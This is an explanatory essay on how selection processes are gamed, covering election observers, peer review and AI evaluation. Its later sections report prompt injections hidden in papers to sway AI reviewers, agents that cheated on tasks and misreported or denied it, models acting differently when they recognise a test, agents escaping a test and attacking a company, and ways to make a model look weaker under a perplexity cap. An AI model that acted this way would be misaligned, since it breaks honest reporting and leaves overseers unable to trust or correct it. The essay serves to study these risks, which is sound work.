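Özkaraca and Pratt suggest that the officials were more receptive because they were far from the events, had no strong loyalties in Kenyan politics and had professional reasons to avoid acting on disputed information. They accept that distance can't explain everything, since the Kenyans readily changed their minds after reading the critical report. Among the Kenyans, the government's replies raised confidence in strong supporters of the imagined president and lowered it in strong opponents, which roughly cancelled out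 in the average. In a country where the government had many more supporters than opponents, the same replies might have raised average confidence.

The founding assembly's delegates would be more like the American officials. They would have little direct knowledge of most of the ten bodies, and they would be reluctant to reject one on disputed evidence. A body that received a bad evaluation could commission a favorable one from an institute with an impressive name.

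### What a verdict still conveys

Honest and dishonest governments both invite observers now, so an invitation is very weak evidence of a government's intentions. Refusing observers is still suspicious in a country without an established democratic reputation. The main evidence is now the observers' verdict, and condemnation is usually stronger evidence than approval.

Suppose that governments rig half of all elections, and that strict observers condemn 60% of the rigged ones and 5% of the fair ones. If they condemn an election, the chance that it was rigged rises from 50% to 92%. If they approve it, the chance falls only to 30%, because they miss 40% of rigged elections. Now suppose that half of all observers are zombies who approve everything, and outsiders can't tell which are which. An approval then leaves a 42% chance that the election was rigged, while a condemnation still means 92%.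 The zombies make approval less valuable to honest governments, which need it most. Someone who could identify the zombies could ignore them and learn as much from the strict observers as before.

Observers can also be wrong to condemn an election. In 2019 the Organization of American States alleged serious irregularities in Bolivia's presidential vote count. The allegation contributed to the removal of President Evo Morales, but later analyses questioned the evidence for it. Judith Kelley's *Election Observers and Their Biases*, which studies observation missions around the world, finds that politics sometimes affects international monitors' verdicts. EPDE warns that fake observers can also spread unsupported claims of fraud about well-run elections.

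A government decides whether to let in the observers who will judge its election. The founding assembly could avoid this problem by appointing its own observers and sending them to any of the ten bodies without warning, at least until the handover, when the winner could decide whether to let observers in, as a host government does.

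## How has peer review held up against authors and reviewers who game it?

When a researcher submits a paper to a journal or conference, the editors ask a few other researchers in the field to assess it and recommend whether to publish it. The editors are the selector, the authors are the entrants, and the reviews are the quality signal. Reviewers often compete with the authors they judge, because the people best able to judge a paper usually work on similar problems and have papers of their own to publish.

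Reviewers have two reasons to lie. They can mark down a rival's paper to make room for their own, or praise a friend's paper in return for a favour. Impartial rules such as random partition remove the first reason but not the second, because the friend may return the favour at a different conference next year.

### Reviewers who choose their papers

Large computer-science conferences usually let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. Software combines the bids with a measure of how closely each paper matches each reviewer's past work to score every pairing, then finds the assignment with the highest total score.

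Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, quote a report that reviewers and authors in one research community "colluded to bid and push for each other's papers". They also describe "torpedo reviewing", in which reviewers bid for papers they dislike in order to reject them. Two or three determined people could use this tactic to hold back a line of research.

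A simulation tested how much a dishonest bid can achieve, using data from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. The dishonest reviewer bid for one target paper and declined all the others. The eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding, but was certain to get it by bidding this way. Even the hundredth-best match had more than a one-in-four chance. The simulation also generated the honest reviewers' bids, so the exact figures may not apply to a real conference.

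As a defence, Jecmen and colleagues propose limiting the chance that any reviewer gets any particular paper. Suppose there are three papers and three reviewers, and each paper needs one reviewer. Each reviewer has a similarity of 10 with a different paper and 8 with the other two. Giving everyone their best match produces a total similarity of 30. To limit every chance to 50%, the conference can toss a coin. On heads, everyone gets their best match, and on tails, everyone gets the next paper along, for a total of 24. The average is 27, so the limit reduces total similarity by 10% on average.

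For a real conference, an algorithm finds the best assignment probabilities within the limit, then draws an assignment from them. With a limit of 50%, it kept 90.8% of the maximum similarity on the ICLR data. Similarity is only a proxy for expertise, so this doesn't show how much worse the reviews would be.

The limit applies to each reviewer separately, so an author with three accomplices, each with an independent 50% chance of getting the paper, would have an 87.5% chance of reaching at least one. Two accomplices on the same paper are especially dangerous because papers typically have three reviewers, and two can outvote the third. The algorithm can therefore keep members of the same group, such as a university department, from reviewing the same paper. In the ICLR test, this did not further worsen the match between reviewers and papers, but the researchers had no data on affiliations and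 formed the groups at random. Real colleagues often share a specialty, so separating them would probably worsen the match more.

Randomizing also adds no penalty for dishonest bidding, so reviewers with nothing to lose will still try it, and will succeed up to half the time. Randomizing doesn't help when reviewers make a deal after learning who has which paper. Jecmen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure how much manipulation their method would prevent at a real conference, because nobody knows which reviewers are cheating.

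### More papers than reviewers can handle

Authors can also put pressure on peer review by submitting more papers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. According to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026), they came from 75,000 authors, and the committee overseeing the reviews tripled to 28,000 people. At least two-thirds of its members therefore had not served the year before. A conference that needs so many new people so quickly can't check them all carefully, which makes it easier for dishonest reviewers to join.

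Submitting more papers also gives authors more chances to get a weak one accepted. If reviewers wrongly accept one weak paper in ten, an author who submits ten such papers has a 65% chance of publishing at least one. The extra submissions leave reviewers with less time for everyone else's papers.

The clearest attempt to limit volume comes from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review, though volunteer moderators screen them. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that people once faced a practical limit on how fast they could produce independent papers, and that AI has put that limit in doubt. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

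The Chinese technology writer 闻乐 (2026) notes that rejected papers count towards the two-paper limit. This is sensible because a weak paper uses up a place the author could have given to a better one. It also means that someone with three good papers has to hold one back.

Submissions rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, while monthly growth had averaged about 2.8% over the previous two years. One month is too little to judge the cap by, and the total might have been higher without it. But most researchers don't write three papers a month, so the cap doesn't affect them. The blogger telescoper (2026) also points out that the cap applies to whoever submits a paper and not to all its authors, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting.

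Conferences have started using AI to help review papers. AAAI added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers, which *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls the largest trial so far. Other AI reviews are not labelled. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the AI-detection company Pangram that classed 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-written and 43% as entirely human-written. Such detection is imperfect, but an author can reasonably guess that an AI model will read the paper.

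### Rewording the abstract

Li and colleagues tested whether authors could raise an AI reviewer's score by changing only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of each paper. Their main experiment used 80 papers that conferences had rejected. Half were written by people and came from ICLR 2025, and half were written by AI systems and came from a conference for AI-generated research.

They rewrote the abstracts in three ways: by paraphrasing without changing the meaning, by writing a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and by exaggerating the paper's importance. For each method, the procedure usually went as follows:

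1. An AI model writes four new versions of the abstract.
2. An AI reviewer reviews the paper six times with each version.
3. If the version with the highest average score beats the current abstract, it replaces it.
4. The process repeats for five rounds.

This amounts to 20 versions and 120 reviews, takes about five minutes and costs about one dollar. Li and colleagues then compared eight new reviews of the final version with eight of the original.

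With the best of the three methods for each paper, average scores rose for more than 60% of papers. Scores vary from one review to the next, so chance alone would often produce a small rise. A better measure is the share of papers with a statistically significant rise, which was about 38%. If each of the three attempts had a 5% chance of a false positive, chance would produce a significant rise for only about 14% of papers.

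The rewording raised scores on the ten-point scale by an average of 1.31 points with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with OpenAI's GPT 5.4 Mini, counting only the papers for which it worked. A single point can matter, since on ICLR's scale a 5 is just below the standard for acceptance and a 6 is just above it.

The method worked on more than half of the papers the AI reviewer had clearly rejected, but on fewer than 30% of borderline ones. Some of that difference may be luck, because a paper with an unusually low first score would tend to score higher the second time anyway.

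Li and colleagues assume that the new abstracts didn't change the papers' merit, because the research stayed the same. Their results mostly support this over the possibility that the new abstracts were clearer and deserved higher marks. The AI reviewers raised their marks for soundness and contribution more than for presentation, though a new abstract can't make an experiment sounder. The paraphrased abstracts also raised scores, even though they added no information. *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, a study from January 2026, likewise found that paraphrasing the abstract raised scores across several models and conferences.

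Authors can game an AI reviewer without knowing which model it is. Abstracts tuned to raise one model's scores also raised other models' scores, though less often. In a further test on 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*, rewording the abstract significantly raised Gemini's scores for four papers and GPT's for only one. These 20 papers were about twice as long as those in the earlier test, so the abstract was a smaller part of what the reviewer read.

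The main limitation is that both reviewers were small, cheap models that Li and colleagues had set to do little reasoning. Stronger models might be harder to fool. But the attackers also had a small budget. For one paper, the original attack had not raised the score significantly, but spending about 17 times as much raised it by roughly another point.

An author can test different versions of an abstract on a copy of an AI reviewer, or on a similar model, before submitting. A human reviewer might be just as easy to impress with the right abstract, but the author can't find it by having the same person read 20 versions.

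### Instructions hidden in the paper

Some authors have tried to influence AI reviewers by hiding instructions in their papers. In July 2025, people found about 18 papers on arXiv with hidden instructions such as "give a positive review only", often in white text on a white background. Human readers can't see this text, but an AI model processes it along with the rest of the paper and may follow it.

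In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted a paper from a biomedical engineering journal because it contained a hidden instruction to AI reviewers. *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (Tomorrow's Publisher, 2026) reports that the authors admitted adding the instruction to a revised version, in white one-point type in the data availability statement. The article also describes a simulation of medical peer review in which hidden instructions sometimes raised the share of recommendations to accept from none to nearly all. Giving the AI reviewers stricter instructions didn't reliably prevent this.

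Hidden instructions are powerful but easy to find once someone looks. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the researcher Nick Brown found one in another paper by searching the file for the word "Ignore". A search like that can't find a reworded abstract, because the rewording looks like ordinary editing.

Conferences have responded with penalties. According to Li and colleagues, the machine-learning conference ICLR and the computer-vision conference CVPR treat hidden instructions as collusion, and ICML, another machine-learning conference, can reject all of an offender's submissions, including those with co-authors. ICML's rule gives co-authors a reason to check one another's work, but it may punish people who knew nothing about the cheating.

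Organisers have also used hidden instructions to catch reviewers. ICML added text to its 2026 submissions telling AI models to include certain phrases in their reviews, and hundreds of reviewers who were not supposed to use AI submitted reviews containing those phrases. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that ICML rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of submissions, over violations of its rules on AI reviewing. Because reviewers are also entrants, a conference can punish a dishonest reviewer by rejecting the reviewer's own paper.

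The trap only catches people who don't notice it. When NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, did the same, the computer scientist Sören Auer found the hidden text by converting the papers to Word documents. He rejected one paper because he thought its authors had added the text, then withdrew that judgement after finding similar text in a second paper. The NeurIPS organisers wouldn't discuss the details for fear of making the method less effective, but that secrecy also misled Auer.

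### Better reviews of honest papers

AI reviewers may write better reviews than people do, even if they are easy to game. King and Worthington compared AI and human reviews of papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before their authors send them to a journal. The human reviews were unusually good. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

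Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same 124 papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the reviews and ranked the AI review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on what it was judging. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. An AI judge might prefer AI writing, so King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and had former journal editors compare a sample. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that the editors also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases.

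Other comparisons are less one-sided. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT in a study of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, mentioned by King and Worthington. AI reviews may also do well partly because they are long. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for people. It covered more of the problems human reviewers had found, but this advantage largely disappeared after adjusting for length.

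King and Worthington's study measured how well reviewers advise authors, so even if the AI reviews were better, they may not be better for deciding what to publish. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI may be good at improving papers but thinks that deciding what to publish still needs an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers. The distinction matters for gaming because the authors who used rapidPeer wanted help with their drafts and had no reason to fool the reviewer, while authors seeking publication do have a reason.

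Suppose an AI reviewer correctly judges 90% of honest papers but only 60% of gamed ones, while a human reviewer correctly judges 75% of honest papers and 70% of gamed ones. The AI is the better choice as long as authors game fewer than 60% of papers. A test on only honest papers would put the AI 15 points ahead and would not reveal this limit. The share of gamed papers would also depend on the choice of reviewer, since authors have more reason to tune their abstracts for an AI once they know its score counts.

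King and Worthington's results therefore don't conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who also used different and weaker models. A test of both properties would need papers whose merit is already known, for example because independent experts had added serious errors to half of them. Each paper would need an honest version and a gamed one, and other experts would have to confirm that the gamed version was no better. The people doing the gaming should earn money when a flawed paper gets through and have time to practise against whichever reviewer they face. They should also try to game the human reviewers, including by offering favours, which wouldn't work on an AI reviewer with no papers of its own. The test should count the editor's final decisions, because an editor might ignore an inflated score or be swayed by it.

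### Which signals have weakened

Writing quality has lost the most value as evidence of effort. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) argues that a polished paper used to show that its authors had spent months on it, but that this is no longer true because of AI, much as with the job proposals that Galdin and Silbert studied. Kostakos recommends that reviewers mostly ignore the writing. That may be hard for AI reviewers, given how much a new abstract can change their opinion of the research itself. The number of papers someone has written and the length of a review are also weaker evidence of effort than they were.

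Checks of specific facts have held up better. A reviewer can still check whether the cited papers exist and whether rerunning the analysis gives the stated results, and AI reduces the work involved. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, supports using these checks to catch papers that fail basic standards of integrity, but warns against treating them as enough to identify good science. A paper can have real references and reproducible results and still ask a pointless question.

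The founding assembly could look up the evidence its ten bodies cite and repeat their calculations, which would expose a careless body but not a competent power-seeking one.

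## What happens when AI systems are the entrants or the judges?

AI companies already compete in a public contest with a published rule. On Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley started in 2023, anyone can type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) reports that people now judge billions of dollars of investment by the results.

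The site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them. The site fits the ratings to all the votes together, so it can rank two models that voters never compared directly.

### Entering many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that the Arena had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

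Luck can explain only a small part of a 100-point gain. If each version gets 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance typically moves its rating by about 6 points, so the best of ten equally good versions would be rated only about 10 points too high. To gain 100 points, a company needs some versions that voters like much more than others. The winning version really is more popular, but it may not be better at anything else. Meta announced Llama 4 with a second-place rating that belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the downloadable version later ranked 32nd.

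Companies also learn from the votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real improvement at answering the kinds of questions people ask. But ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of voters, and such judges can be easy to fool. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues built a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question, and it won 86.5% of its comparisons on a popular test with an AI judge.

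LMArena, which operates the Arena, thanked the researchers and promised improvements in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, but disputed some of their facts. It objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the leaderboard and put the true share at 40.9%. Most of this gap comes from how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9% of the data to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to models with only their weights published, or 38.6% in total. The researchers aren't neutral either, since several work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

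"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would remove most of the benefit of entering many versions if companies couldn't run the same test elsewhere, but a company with enough users can run it on its own website.

The Arena has since become a business, valued at $1.7 billion in January 2026, that sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks. Critics still doubt what its votes measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards reward answers that persuade typical users, which is different from doing well on long tasks with real consequences. A founding assembly that let the public vote on ten bodies' answers would have the same problem, because most voters could not check whether an answer was right.

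### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed helping judges who can't check an answer by having two AI systems argue about it. The systems take opposite sides, a person picks the winner, and the systems are trained to win. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

Suppose two systems disagree about whether 1,024 payments add up to $5 million, and the judge has time to check only a few sums.

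1. The challenger asks for the totals of the first and second halves of the list.
2. If the two totals don't add up to $5 million, the judge can see the mistake.
3. If they do add up but the overall claim is false, at least one half must be wrong, and the challenger picks it.
4. They split that half again, and after ten rounds they are arguing about one payment, which the judge compares with the receipt.

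The judge has checked ten additions and one receipt instead of 1,023 additions and 1,024 receipts. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, the same idea lets a judge with limited computing power settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems believed to be far too hard to check directly.

The challenger won because it knew which half was wrong, but in a complicated argument an honest debater may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the faulty step. A dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument with thousands of plausible steps. Beth Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments in 2020. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a remedy in which one system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They prove that the honest system can win without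 much more computation than its opponent uses, provided the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates, a condition that real arguments may not meet.

In most debate experiments, a judge answers questions about a story that only the debaters have read. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used people as debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% when they had neither the story nor any arguments. For AI judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

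Part of this success came from letting the debaters quote the story and having software verify the quotations. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks, and debate beat consultancy on all of them. But debate was clearly better than letting the AI judge answer alone only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. On mathematics and logic questions, where judge and debaters saw the same material, the results were mixed.

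Results from 2025 are mixed. Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and found that debate beat a single adviser by about 10 percentage points. Sceptics improved, but less than people with mainstream views. Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is much stronger than its overseer. At a gap of 400 rating points, the success rate was about 52% in a debate game and less than 14% in three other games. An assembly could hardly give away lasting power based on a procedure that works about half the time.

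Debate would also fail the founding assembly if neither side had a reason to expose the other. Two power-seeking bodies could agree beforehand to argue only about harmless points. Even honest rivals can settle only the question they are debating, not how either would use its authority.

### Persuasion with nobody to object

In debates, persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Studies of AI persuasion without an opponent have found nearly the reverse.

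The largest of these studies, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 AI models. The team tried several ways of making the models more persuasive, including one in which a second model scored possible replies by how persuasive they were likely to be and sent the highest-scoring one. This kind of training increased persuasion by up to 51%, and changing the models' instructions increased it by up to 27%. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 factual claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

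The most persuasive strategy was to give people a lot of information. When the researchers told GPT-4o to do this, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people were persuaded, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more persuasive. Either way, a judge who has no time to check the claims may not know which are false.

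Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) measured the damage to judgement more directly by having an AI model try to steer people towards particular answers in a quiz. People's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points when the model argued for correct answers and fell by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones. In both cases, the model was more persuasive than humans who could earn money by succeeding.

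Models can also learn to mislead when nobody asks them to. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval, a common technique, then gave people only a few minutes to judge each answer. The models didn't get better at the tasks, but people approved incorrect answers 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming problems.

The debate experiments probably produced different results because they included an opponent, who has a reason to point out a false claim before the judge decides. An assembly that reads ten bodies' submissions one at a time is closer to the persuasion studies. It could let each body challenge the others' submissions, but the challengers would need access to the same evidence and enough time to find the problems.

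### Deliberation in AI teams

One of the ten applicants is a panel of AI systems under a human chair. If its members share their reasoning and criticise one another, its transcript will look careful. It would be useful to know whether teams that work this way also behave better.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single AI agents and to teams. Ten tasks were set in a simulated consultancy and came from US government enforcement actions, and two were software projects. The teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In a scenario about profits from loans, described in *Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* (2026), a single agent scored 0.1 out of 1 for business and 1 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

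Some of this may be a trade-off. An agent that refuses a harmful plan scores well on ethics and badly on business, and a team might simply be better at completing the task.

*Multi-Agent Alignment Degradation* instead blames diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group assumes someone else will deal with a problem. If that is right, more discussion may not make a team safer, because it gives everyone another chance to leave the problem to others.

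AI agents can also use other agents' behavior as an excuse for their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that justified continuing the attack by citing what its peers were doing.

Discussion also seems to do little for accuracy. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues compared AI agents that discussed their answers with agents that answered separately and took a majority vote. The vote alone accounted for most of the improvement over a single agent. (These agents were trying to agree on an answer, not to win over a judge, so the result doesn't count against debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it.)

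The founding assembly should therefore be cautious about crediting an AI panel for how much discussion its transcript contains. It might prefer panels that make one member responsible for safety, since that member would find it harder to leave problems to the others. But if the assembly rewarded this, every panel would appoint a safety lead, and some would instruct theirs to approve everything.

### Entrants that recognise the test

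AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges that its newer models often recognise tests and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of runs it considered whether it was being evaluated, as reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning.

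A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. During safety audits, Anthropic examined its models' internal workings and had another model judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic published little about how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether suspecting a test made the model behave better or worse.

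In July 2026 an older model, Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during an AISI test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or awareness of the test.

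A small experiment shows how much this can matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

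An evaluator who used only the labelled version would conclude that the older model cheats nearly eight times as often as the newer one. Without the label, it cheats less than twice as often. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Real evaluators also don't label their tests like this, but a model that can work out that it is being tested may not need a label to change its behaviour.

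Cheating rates differ widely, even between models from the same company. The security firm Gray Swan gives AI agents ordinary tasks that they can complete by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was using. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, averaged over 25 scenarios. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

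A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be luck, and useful to anyone choosing an agent for this kind of work. Smaller gaps may depend on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie in Gray Swan's results, but on a benchmark that peralice helped run, Opus cheated about three times as often. At first, peralice suspected that some of the few cases recorded against Fable were grading errors, but a closer look showed that Fable had misdescribed its own solutions, giving numbers that didn't match its code.

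Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops developers from training models on them but doesn't stop a model from recognising a test. A high cheating rate is therefore better evidence than a low one. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model suspected a simulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated, and most denied it when asked, so interviewing a model after the trial wouldn't reliably show whether it had cheated.

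Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, as a selector might read a committee's private notes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can also make the monitor less informative.

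### A score that labs would want to make worse

In every contest discussed so far, the entrants want a high score. In late 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure for limiting AI, but a limit gives developers a reason to make their systems look weak.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next, then

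loss = the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gives the correct fragment a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. The next range Pachocki discusses is 0.68 to 0.70. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to pass a limit until they could monitor their models well enough.

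A company can't easily fake a good perplexity, because the model has to predict text it has never seen. Making a model look worse is much easier. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. Less obviously, a developer could mix a little noise into the model's predictions and remove it afterwards. Giving 10% of the probability to random fragments could raise the loss by about 0.1, for example from 0.68 to 0.78.

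Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's figures and praising Pachocki's openness. Kaplan objected that loss is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable, and that using it as the measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for successful outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss of about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the capability index Kaplan used and o1 scored 142.5, because o1 had much more reinforcement learning.

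Figures from other sources support this point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved a great deal in those almost three years. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight models and estimated that models with the same perplexity still gained 6.9 points a year on a capability index, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models. If that holds for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress by less, since companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

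A limit that halved the speed of progress could still be worth having, and Mowshowitz considers perplexity one useful measure among several. The larger difficulty is that each company now measures loss on its own private code, so their figures aren't comparable. A company close to a limit could also raise its loss by switching to code that is harder to predict. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies and using independent testers, and thinks scrutiny by regulators might deter gaming. The evaluators would need to choose the test text themselves and test the original model before the company could alter it.

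## Which ways of selecting are hardest to game?

Selection is harder to game when entrants must commit before the selector decides, preferably at random, what to check. Evaluators use this defence when they test a model before its developer can alter it. It also works elsewhere, and elections have the most developed version.

### Checking after commitment

A risk-limiting audit checks whether voting machines named the right winner. Its *risk limit* is the largest chance it allows of confirming a wrong result. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) and *SOBA* (2011) describe procedures that go roughly like this:

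1. Voters mark paper ballots. Officials store them and list how many there are and where, in a document called the ballot manifest.
2. Officials publish the machine count and choose a risk limit. The limit and the winner's margin determine how many ballots to examine first.
3. Observers and officials roll dice in public. The result is the starting number for a published program that picks ballots at random, so anyone can rerun the program and get the same list.
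4. Auditors examine those ballots by hand.
5. If the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough, they stop. Otherwise they draw more ballots, and if necessary they count them all.

Suppose the machines gave one candidate 55% of the vote and the other 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. In a *ballot-polling* audit, the auditors keep a running number that starts at 1. They multiply it by 1.1 (55/50) for each ballot that favours the reported winner and by 0.9 (45/50) for each ballot that favours the loser. They stop when it reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. If the election was really a tie, the two multipliers average 1, so the chance that the number ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The chance is smaller if the reported winner really lost.

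If the machines were right, this takes about 600 ballots on average, whether 100,000 people voted or 10 million. For example, 600 ballots that split 330 to 270 would be just enough, because

1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ ≈ 20.2

A *comparison* audit needs far fewer ballots, because the auditors compare each one with the machine's record of it. Switching one vote between two candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the machines must have misread at least 5% of the ballots to report a 10-point win for someone who didn't win. If they did, the chance that 59 randomly chosen ballots all match their records is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, so the auditors can stop after 59 matches in a row.

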